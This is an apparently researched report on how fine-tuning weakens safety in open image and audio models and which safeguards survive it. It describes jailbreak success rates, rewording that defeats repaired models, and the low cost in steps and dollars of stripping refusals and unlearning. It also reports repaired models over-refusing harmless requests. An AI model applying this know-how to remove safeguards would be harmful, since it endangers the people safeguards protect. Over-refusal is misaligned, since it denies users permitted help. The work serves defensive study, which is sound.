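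The method worked less well with Vicuna, a different text model. The merged version had a JSR of about 1% on both text and images, and it refused 31.1% of the harmless questions, compared with 92.8% for the safe model it came from. But its accuracy on image tests was only 49.4%, down from 61.1% before any repair. Anyone who modifies a model this way therefore has to measure usefulness as well as safety after merging.

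A modifier who has no safety data can retrain a model on harmless data, but this may only partly remove bad behaviour. Gulati and Raval retrained their rank-128 model on about 2,000 harmless image examples from an unrelated subject. Its score on image questions improved by 42%, from 70.71 to 40.79, but remained far above its original 1.37. Part of that improvement may come from the model learning to write different-looking answers. In Rao and colleagues' text models, an apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

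Gulati and Raval also tried correcting the model while it ran. They calculated the average difference between the damaged model's internal vectors and the original's, and subtracted it at one layer as the model wrote each answer. The best score was 50.36. Subtracting it at the same strength at another layer gave 69.09, almost no improvement, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Someone using this method has to search for a setting that works, and has to apply the correction wherever the model runs because the weights stay damaged.

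More recent corrections of this kind face the same trade-off. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple correction made Gemma-3-12B much safer but less useful, apparently by biasing it towards refusal. A more selective version balanced safety and usefulness better.

### Repairs that depend on wording

A low JSR after repair can also be misleading. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, the dataset that supplied the safety examples in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The model's JSR on the VLGuard test fell from 64.25% to 0.23%. The researchers then tried three versions of each harmful request, making a trivial change to the wording but not to what it asked for. At least one version got a harmful answer for 54.98% of the requests.

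This happened because harmful requests in the safety data tended to open with certain words and harmless ones with others, so the model had partly learned to respond to the opening. The same shortcut also led the repaired model to refuse harmless requests. It refused 4.48% of them as originally worded and 91.76% after a similarly trivial change.

The safety examples still helped after the rewording, since the unrepaired model gave harmful answers in 90.27% of cases under the same three attempts. Lee and colleagues' repaired model also did well on several tests from other sources, including one made of prompts designed to get around refusals. It can't have relied on opening words alone, but it refused 73.2% of harmless questions, which suggests that it had learned to refuse too broadly.

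Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on a common set of questions about pictures was 78.53% before the repair and 78.23% after. To find it, the clinic would have to reword harmful and harmless requests and compare the results. It could also check the safety data before training and rewrite examples until both kinds of request opened in similar ways.

Chen and colleagues had better results with unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to give harmful answers without teaching it a standard refusal. This gives the model less opportunity to link refusing with a particular phrase. With the better of two methods, the JSR was 1.29% before rewording and 10.18% after, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.25% to 7.56%. Accuracy on the picture questions fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues assumed that whoever modifies the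 model wants it to stay safe, so their tests do not show whether unlearning would survive further training by someone hostile.

Unlearning also changes what the user sees. The unlearned model explicitly refused only 4.75% of the harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%. An irrelevant answer may be acceptable when someone is trying to misuse the model, but it would be a poor response to a frightened patient who asks the clinic's model about an overdose. A good answer would decline to give dangerous details and tell the patient how to get help.

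## What fine-tuning does to safety in models that take audio

Training a model on the museum's oral history archive could make it answer harmful questions it used to refuse, even though the archive contains nothing dangerous. The main evidence is *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), in which Roh and Houmansadr trained three open models on harmless speech and then tested them with harmful spoken requests.

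### What harmless speech did to three models

The models were Audio Flamingo 3 from NVIDIA, Kimi-Audio from Moonshot AI and Qwen2.5-Omni from Alibaba, each with about 7 billion parameters. Most of the training used 6,083 recordings of native speakers asking factual questions in 11 English accents. The researchers froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA adapters on the backbones, which is probably what the museum would do too. Each run needed only one GPU.

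They then played each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test. Before fine-tuning, the jailbreak success rate was 7.69% for Audio Flamingo 3, 4.62% for Kimi-Audio and 0.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni, which answered only one request. On a broader set of 939 prompts, the rates were 11.71%, 14.16% and 3.41%, respectively.

Training on randomly chosen harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate (JSR) in most conditions, to at most 32.69%. Training on harmless questions chosen because their vectors lay close to those of harmful requests did much more damage, and Kimi-Audio then answered 87.12% of the AdvBench requests.

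The higher figure is the study's headline, but the lower one, 32.69%, is more relevant to the museum, which would not choose recordings for their closeness to anything harmful. An honest project could still exceed 32.69%, because an archive of one region's speech isn't a random sample and could be closer to harmful requests than a random mixture would be.

The damage also depended heavily on the data. After training on selected multiple-choice questions, Kimi-Audio's JSR on AdvBench reached 71.15%, while the other two models' JSRs stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting values. In a test they call exploratory, the researchers added background noise to the questions that had produced the 87.12% JSR. The JSR fell to 0.96% with café noise and to 18.46% with traffic noise.

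Such large swings are a reason not to give much weight to any single figure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety results for text models varied a surprising amount after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

An ordinary ability test might not have revealed the problem. On four kinds of reasoning question, Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's rose from 59.5% to 60.2%. Roh and Houmansadr conclude that the training damaged safety in particular and left general ability almost intact. The evidence is weaker for Audio Flamingo 3, which fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so the model scored about as well as guessing both before and after fine-tuning, and the test can't show whether it lost any ability.

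All the harmful requests came in one synthetic voice, and human voices might produce different results. All three models use encoders from the Whisper family, which OpenAI developed for speech recognition. But the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes a new encoder called AuT, and Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models like these, or on the original three.

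### The same questions as text and as sound

Roh and Houmansadr also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same questions. They could not do this with Kimi-Audio because its public training software requires audio. The table compares the results for one selection of questions, chosen because they are close in meaning to harmful requests. All figures are JSRs on spoken AdvBench requests.

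| Model | Before training | After training on text | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Text made Audio Flamingo 3 safer and audio made it less safe. Both damaged Qwen2.5-Omni, and text did more damage than audio.

The researchers attribute the difference to how each model connects sound to its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 has a projector that compresses sound into a narrow region, far from the vectors for written language. Safety training on text barely covers that region, so fine-tuning on recordings can easily weaken refusals there, while fine-tuning on text does not affect them. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on almost unchanged, and its spoken and written requests lie close together. Fine-tuning on text therefore acts directly on the region where the model learned to refuse, and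 it weakens refusals of spoken requests as well.

Separate work on Qwen2.5-Omni supports the second half of this explanation. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) looked for a difference in how the model internally represents harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much refusal depended on it. A difference found using only written requests accounted for refusals of spoken requests almost as well (99%) as one found using speech. The model evidently uses much of the same mechanism to refuse both.

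There is no matching result for Audio Flamingo 3, so the first half of the explanation is less certain. The two models started from the same text model, Qwen2.5-7B, but their developers trained them differently afterwards, and Roh and Houmansadr fine-tuned them with different settings. Either difference could explain part of the contrast. Training one model with two different projectors would be a better test.

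A result from one modality can mislead about another in either direction. Someone who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on written questions might see no reason to test it with speech, and would miss the rise from 0.19% to 16.35%. Someone who saw that text training made Audio Flamingo 3 safer might wrongly assume that training on recordings of the same questions would too. Gulati and Raval found a similar problem with images, where text-only questions showed much less of the damage to Gemma3-4B than questions with pictures did.

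### Does the model still recognise harm?

Roh and Houmansadr argue that a model that answers a dangerous question still recognises the danger. They call this a dissociation between recognition and refusal.

To measure refusal inside the models, the researchers computed a refusal direction by averaging the internal vectors for requests that the original model had refused and subtracting the average for requests that it had answered. The further a new request's vector points along this direction, the stronger the signal to refuse. Near the end of Audio Flamingo 3's backbone, the signal averaged about 186 before fine-tuning. It fell to about 34 in the version with a JSR of 20.19% and to about 8 in a version with a JSR of 32.12%. It stayed near its original strength in the version trained on text, which had become safer.

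The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. The original model refused 519 requests and answered one, compared with 480 and 40 for Audio Flamingo 3. Its refusal direction therefore depends on a single answered request and may partly reflect that request's subject or wording. The signal also doesn't track how many harmful requests the model answers. It fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and to 42 after text training, although the text-trained version answered considerably more harmful requests.

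These measurements show a weaker refusal signal, at least in Audio Flamingo 3, but they don't show whether the models still recognize harmful requests. The researchers point out that the encoders stayed frozen, so the information reaching the backbone was unchanged, but that doesn't show what the backbone did with it. Better evidence is that a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests made the models refuse again. A model can hardly follow that instruction without telling harmful requests from others, unless it refuses everything. Roh and Houmansadr don't report how many harmless requests the models refused with the instruction in place, so it is likely but not established that the models still recognize harmful ones.

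Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a text model's vectors at the end of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt group by whether the model will refuse. To check that the two signals differ, they added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made the models answer "yes", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "no".

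Deliberately training text models to accept harmful requests barely changed their harmfulness signal, which suggests that text models, like audio models, can still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. Roh and Houmansadr contrast the two and believe that fine-tuning overwrites both recognition and refusal in text models.

If a model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, a developer could use that recognition to catch them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's harmfulness signal. For one model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. A training method called *HARC* (2026) ties the harmfulness signal to refusal, which should make it harder to suppress one without the other. Both projects used text models.

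Foo and Lee show that a signal researchers can read inside an audio model does not necessarily affect the model's behavior much. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, they could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but erasing that difference affected refusal only about a seventieth as much as erasing it in a middle layer. They were also partly detecting wording, because their harmless prompts followed templates. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect in the middle layer fell from 7.10 to 1.79 on their scale.

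Weakening the refusal signal doesn't always produce harmful answers. Foo and Lee reduced it by similar amounts in four models. Three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with only a tenth of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Evaluators therefore have to read a model's answers, whether its internal signals look alarming or reassuring.

### Screening the training data

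The museum could try to leave out the recordings most likely to cause damage, but a filter for offensive content won't find them, because nothing in them is offensive. In the study, one of the recordings closest to a harmful request was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed. It resembled a request about breaking into a company's network, but only in the encoder's vectors.

Screening uses the same vectors. Software measures how far each training recording is from the most similar request in a collection of harmful ones, and the modifier trains only on the furthest recordings. The comparison can focus on what the speaker says or on how the recording sounds. Roh and Houmansadr tried both, keeping the furthest quarter, half or three-quarters of the data.

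This worked well for Audio Flamingo 3, whose JSR ended below its original level in all 12 comparisons. Its AdvBench rate fell from 7.69% to between 1.35% and 5.96%. Results for Kimi-Audio were mixed. Screening by meaning lowered its AdvBench rate from 4.62% to between 0.19% and 3.27%, but in one of the three cases its rate on the broader test rose from 14.16% to 23.32%. When the researchers screened by sound and kept half the data, its AdvBench rate was 21.54%.

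Screening failed for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its rate rose from 0.19% to between 1.73% and 10.77% on AdvBench, and from 3.41% to as much as 21.30% on the broader test. The paper also lists a drop to 1.73% on the broader test, but this is probably a copying error, because no whole number of answers out of 939 gives that percentage and it matches the AdvBench result beside it. Roh and Houmansadr suggest that any further training, however distant the data, easily disturbs a model with an almost perfect record.

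Even where screening works, it leaves less data for training. If the museum kept only a quarter of its 28 hours of speech, it would have seven hours left. Screening by sound might also remove some of the accents the museum wants the model to learn.

A finer method scores each example by how it would change the model's weights. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each harmless example's effect with the effects of safety training and harmful training, and scored the example as riskier the more its effect resembled that of harmful training. They developed the method on text models, and it transferred between models of different designs and sizes.

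Their measurements are also a reason to test safety throughout training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, its weights at first moved quickly in the harmful direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. A test partway through could therefore have looked reassuring.

The kind of answers in the training data may also matter. When Roh and Houmansadr trained on examples with written reasoning, Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench rate barely changed, ending between 7.69% and 8.27%, and its rate on the broader test fell. Qwen2.5-Omni's AdvBench rate stayed near 1%. The models sometimes started to comply and then corrected themselves while reasoning.

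### A safety instruction at run time

The simpler remedy is a system prompt, text that an application places before every conversation. Roh and Houmansadr told the models to politely refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and to explain why. They tested this on one badly damaged version of each model.

| Model and test | Original | After fine-tuning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
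| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.69% | 24.42% | 0.00% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, broader test | 11.71% | 21.41% | 5.86% |
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.62% | 65.58% | 0.00% |
| Kimi-Audio, broader test | 14.16% | 17.78% | 0.43% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.19% | 30.09% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, broader test | 3.41% | 24.92% | 5.92% |

The instruction worked far better than screening for Qwen2.5-Omni, although even with the instruction the model did slightly worse than the original on both tests. The Kimi-Audio version in this test had a JSR of 65.58%, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would also work on the version that reached 87.12%.

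The instruction can protect people only if whoever runs the model puts it before the conversation. The museum can build it into its own application, where visitors can't remove it, but a fraud ring that downloads the museum's model can leave it out. An honest user, such as another museum, may also run the damaged model without the instruction if the first museum doesn't mention it when publishing the model.

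Adding safety examples to the training data would change the model's weights, so the protection would be included whenever the model is shared. But fewer safety examples have been available for audio than for text or images. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues describe safety datasets made for audio models as notably absent. They also report that it is hard to make these models safer with ordinary safety fine-tuning without making them refuse too many harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off with images.

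### Sound and pictures together

A visitor could photograph an object in the museum and ask about it aloud, so the model also has to refuse harmful requests that combine sound and pictures. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 11 models as their developers released them. They made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, using text, speech, images, video and combinations of these. They counted only the requests that a model had understood, so that a failure to understand would not be mistaken for safe behaviour.

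All 11 models became less safe as the inputs became more complex. Qwen3-Omni gave harmful answers to 11.23% of requests in one modality, 21.45% in two, and 24.18% in all three (text, sound and pictures). VITA-1.5, another open model, gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen3-Omni to single-modality requests, at 5.06%, but its rate rose to 36.57% with all three, so a developer who tested each modality separately would have badly underestimated its risk.

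The baseline JSR also depends on the test. Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one spoken AdvBench request in the audio study, but gave harmful answers to 18.43% of the single-modality requests here. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, so an evaluator can't use a JSR from one as the baseline for the other.

Pan and colleagues also tried to make one of the weaker models, MiniCPM-o 2.6, safer by training it on existing safety data. The table shows the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer.

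| Version of MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.62% | 62.32% | 49.75% | 61.30% |
| Trained on text safety data | 5.72% | 40.48% | 26.82% | 40.14% |
| Trained on image-and-text safety data | 5.62% | 13.56% | 16.87% | 25.20% |

The image-and-text safety data contained no speech, but it still considerably improved safety on speech. Each dataset restored the most safety on the kind of input it contained. Requests that combined images, text and speech remained the hardest for the better-trained version to refuse, and converting the safety data into the same combination helped only slightly more.

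Strengthening a model's refusal signal at run time can also help across modalities. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) took this signal from written requests and used it to make five models refuse more harmful images and videos. They had to correct for the presence of a picture, since one setting without that correction made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of harmless queries. They did not test audio or fine-tuned models. Anyone running the weights could also switch the method off, just as they could delete a safety instruction.

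No one appears to have measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects a model's responses to requests that combine sound and pictures. The museum would have to test this itself by giving the model the same combined requests before and after fine-tuning.

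## Choosing safeguards that outlast fine-tuning

Safety examples, merging and a standing instruction to refuse can help a clinic or museum that wants its modified model to stay safe. They don't help a clinic that never runs a safety test, and a fraud ring will leave them out. A developer who wants protection in those cases has to build it into the weights before release.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make this harder. Refusal adds very little difficulty, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that developers can't treat it as a durable safeguard in an open release. Other safeguards differ in which resources someone needs to remove them, and specialist data is usually harder to get than more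 GPU time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so someone fine-tuning it only has to remove the refusals. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, that person has to teach the model the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter text models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on related but harmless facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones.

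Their filter first uses a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", to flag documents that contain enough of them. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, can then select which flagged documents to remove. For most of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, with the list and classifier together, which removed 4.96%.

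The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge answers without seeing the alternatives side by side, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist text over about 10,000 steps, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the removed knowledge either, whereas the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. So the clinic that never tests its model can't restore dangerous knowledge by accident if its own data doesn't contain any.

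However, the evidence comes from fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on a public test with four choices per question. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general science. Thinking Machines raises this possibility, but also argues that much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental results, which a model learns from specific documents and can't easily deduce. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering used for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of a filter probably matter a good deal.

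Filtering also works much better against some threats than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can keep a whole field of science or engineering out of a model, but has not produced durable protection against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or answering harmful requests. A fraud ring that wants persuasive phone calls needs fluent, friendly speech, which no developer would filter out.

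### What filtering costs each side

The classifier added only 0.83% to the number of operations in training, but filtering probably added a larger share to the cost. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which comes to about $11,300 at Sarı's on-demand price. By the formula for full training, training a model of this size on 550 billion tokens would take about 21,300 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, or $84,000. Filtering may therefore have added about 13% to the bill. The GPUs may have been idle for part of the filtering run, because the keyword stage runs on ordinary processors.

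Filtering mistakes can be more expensive to fix, because a developer may discover only after a long training run that the filter missed something, and might then have to train again from the start. The filter also discards useful documents. If it removes virology, a vaccine laboratory adapting the model will have to train it on virology, just as a hostile group would.

For that group, the extra computing is affordable. Each attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200s, the H100's successor with more memory. At the H100's hourly price, that comes to around $130. Casper and colleagues similarly note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

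Data is a larger obstacle. The 305 million tokens came from two passes through the same text, which held about 115 million words, the equivalent of 1,100 long books. Someone had already assembled this text for research, and it wasn't enough to undo the filter. To undo it, a group would need more text, better text or a more efficient way of training. It is unclear how much this would delay a determined group, because much of the relevant science is in published papers.

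### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information the user provides. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent that searches the web could find the same kind of text itself.

The researchers partly closed this gap with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes text on the dangerous subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

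Arguably, this failure matters little, since anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues say about searching the web. But finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and they expect that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant as well as a worse source of facts.

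Supplying the information to a multimodal model takes even less work. A user can photograph a textbook page or play a recorded lecture, and a model that reads and listens well will take in the contents.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The extra training made the model better at coding, but also better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced its improvement at breaking into software to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

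It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Both models had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, into working attacks, with three attempts per flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for both models and two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
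| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 83% of the 57.2 points that further training had added to Kimi K3's score, so anyone who downloads it still gets a model that is far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

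Two things probably explain why Moonshot's cuts achieved so much less than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from a finished model, so Kimi K3 kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than weapons biology overlaps with the rest of a model's knowledge. A model that can find and fix a bug already has much of what it needs to exploit one. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

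The comparison doesn't show how durable the reduction is, because Moonshot tested the model before anyone fine-tuned it. A hostile group could try to recover the 9.5 points by training on security tasks, which software can score automatically. But it may not bother, because DeepSeek's model is also free to download and scored higher than the released Kimi. Removing the material therefore added little to the cost of the best hacking tool available.

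Moonshot says it aimed to avoid pushing open models beyond what closed ones could already do, and that the released model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. For evaluators, the most useful part is the comparison of the same model's scores with and without the safeguard. Few developers publish this comparison, and without it evaluators can't tell how much of a low score the safeguard explains.

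### Filtering smaller pieces, and training against what remains

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead trained models that skipped individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping the models' knowledge of biology. In that setting, a document filter might miss two paragraphs on treating malaria in a travel memoir.

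Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which counters the concern that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

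The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and restoring that knowledge is much easier than one might expect from that number. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data filtered by document or by token, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering.

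Glarou and Jaggi also tried a more active approach. They left the medical documents out of ordinary training, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the number of tokens needed to undo each method.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
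|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the fine-tuning needed by a factor of about 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. It requires roughly 2% more training steps and somewhat worsens performance in neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, performance on biology questions fell a little further than with document filtering alone, while general text prediction hardly changed.

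This protection still adds little to the cost of fine-tuning. By the formula, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 44 seconds on an H100 and costs 5 cents, compared with a fifth of a cent after filtering alone. The result matters because the ratio grew with model size, but nobody can tell from models of up to 1 billion parameters whether it would keep growing in a model a hundred times larger.

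These counts are also far lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model predicted medical papers well, which it may do partly by picking up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that undid each safeguard fastest. On medical questions, their suppressed model scored lower than the document-filtered one throughout a longer attack, although by the end it scored no lower than the token-filtered one. A claim that a safeguard withstands a given number of fine-tuning tokens therefore means little without a description of the test used.

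### Unlearning what the model already knows

A developer can't filter a finished model's training data without training the model again. Making the model unlearn a dangerous subject takes less compute. RMU, a common unlearning method, trains the model on two sets of text. For text on the dangerous subject, it pushes the model's internal vectors towards a random direction, so that later layers receive something close to noise. For all other text, it keeps the vectors as they were. Circuit breaking does something similar, but pushes each vector towards a right angle with its original direction.

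Unlearning methods such as circuit breaking can look as good as filtering until someone fine-tunes the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model couldn't see the choices. But it held up less well than filtering under further training, even on harmless text. Unlearning had probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights, so almost any change to them could disturb that suppression.

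Developers often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the same safeguards do much worse when other researchers attack them. Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently undoes the leading methods within dozens of steps, and that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Part of the gap arises because each project chooses its own attacks and measures, a practice that *TamperBench* (2026) criticises.

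Several hundred steps of fine-tuning cost little. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 30,000 tokens per step, so 300 steps would use about 9 million tokens. With LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, that takes about 15 minutes on an H100 and costs roughly a dollar. Unlearning raises the cost of a modification from cents to perhaps a dollar, and the modifier still needs some data on the subject.

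Another idea is to teach the model false facts about the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the specialist papers to include errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and filtered models trained on the false papers often scored higher on tests of the real subject. The researchers suspect that even false papers familiarised the models with the field's concepts, which helped them guess correctly.

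### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary unlearning judges the model as it is at the end of training. Tamper-resistant training judges it by what it would become after an attack. The best-known example is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the software repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack went. It then adjusts the original so that the next attack will go worse. If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, the training pursues two goals together:

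keep the error on ordinary text, L_ordinary(θ), low

make the error on harmful text after the attack, L_harmful(attack(θ)), high

In effect, the developer searches for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. The search takes a lot of compute because each adjustment requires several steps of simulated fine-tuning.

The 2024 paper reported that TAR resisted attacks lasting thousands of steps, but two later independent studies found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning. They also found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues cited both studies when they left TAR out of their 2025 comparison with filtering, and described the method as resource-intensive and delicate.

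The weakness is probably that a developer can simulate only some attacks during training, and a model that resists those may still fail against one that uses different data or settings. Casper and colleagues observe that such methods have used only a narrow range of attacks in training, and suggest that a wider range might help. Adding more attacks would make the training even more expensive.

### Models that stop working when misused

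A self-degrading model is meant to lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm, so an attacker who removes its refusals is left with a model that can't do anything well.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that pair a harmful request with a well-written answer to something else. Asked how to kill someone, the model explains how to make coffee. To get a harmful answer, an attacker has to make it more likely than the coffee answer, which makes the coffee answer less likely. Because the model uses the same abilities for the coffee answer as for its other good answers, the attack should damage those too.

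In the developers' tests, models trained this way lost much of their general ability after harmful fine-tuning but kept it after harmless fine-tuning. The method costs little, and a developer can add it at any stage of training. The mathematical argument behind it is limited, because it shows only that such damage can occur under certain conditions in a simplified model.

The attacker also loses very little if the fine-tuned copy is useless, because the original download is untouched and another attempt costs a dollar. The safeguard therefore works only if every affordable attempt fails, and a coding agent can make many attempts. Irrelevant answers also don't help honest users, the same drawback that unlearning had in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

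Some defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning fail without any fine-tuning at all, according to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

### Watermarks in speech and pictures

Models that produce speech or images can do harm through their output, as when a fraud ring imitates a grandson's voice in calls to a pensioner. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output that software can detect later. It doesn't prevent the harm, but it helps a phone company or a court establish where a recording came from, provided someone checks.

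Whether a watermark survives an open release depends on where the developer puts it. A provider that hosts its model can add the watermark to each recording or picture before sending it out, but anyone running an open model can delete that step. The developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, so that everything the model produces carries it. Casper and colleagues describe this type as harder to tamper with, but they also cite surveys that found a persistent trade-off between making a watermark robust and keeping it imperceptible.

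Even a watermark built into the weights depends on the layers that produce the sound or picture, so someone who retrains those layers for another purpose, such as a regional accent, may weaken it without noticing. A hostile modifier can avoid the watermark altogether. With Qwen3-Omni, for example, they can send the written answer to a different speech generator instead of the Talker, which bypasses any watermark in the Talker.

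Other watermarks identify the model rather than its output. A developer can train the model to give a distinctive response to a secret question, or spread a faint pattern across its weights. Researchers can also test statistically, without a watermark, whether one set of weights descends from another. Casper and colleagues see these methods mainly as ways to study how models spread and to enforce licences. The methods could help a developer discover that a popular "new" model is an altered copy of its own, but only if the developer can inspect that model's weights or at least its answers.

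### Parts that the developer keeps back

Someone who modifies an open model can't misuse a component that isn't in the download. Most of the open models described earlier can't generate speech, so a fraud ring that wants to use one for phone calls has to connect it to a separate speech system. A developer whose model does generate speech can withhold the component that copies a voice from a sample and release only a few ready-made voices.

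Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice shows why that decision has to come before release. In August 2025, the company published this open speech generator, which could imitate a voice from a short recording. It removed the code in early September, saying people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. Others had already copied the code and weights, and those copies still worked. When Microsoft released a smaller version in December, it supplied the voices in encoded form and left out the component needed to encode new ones.

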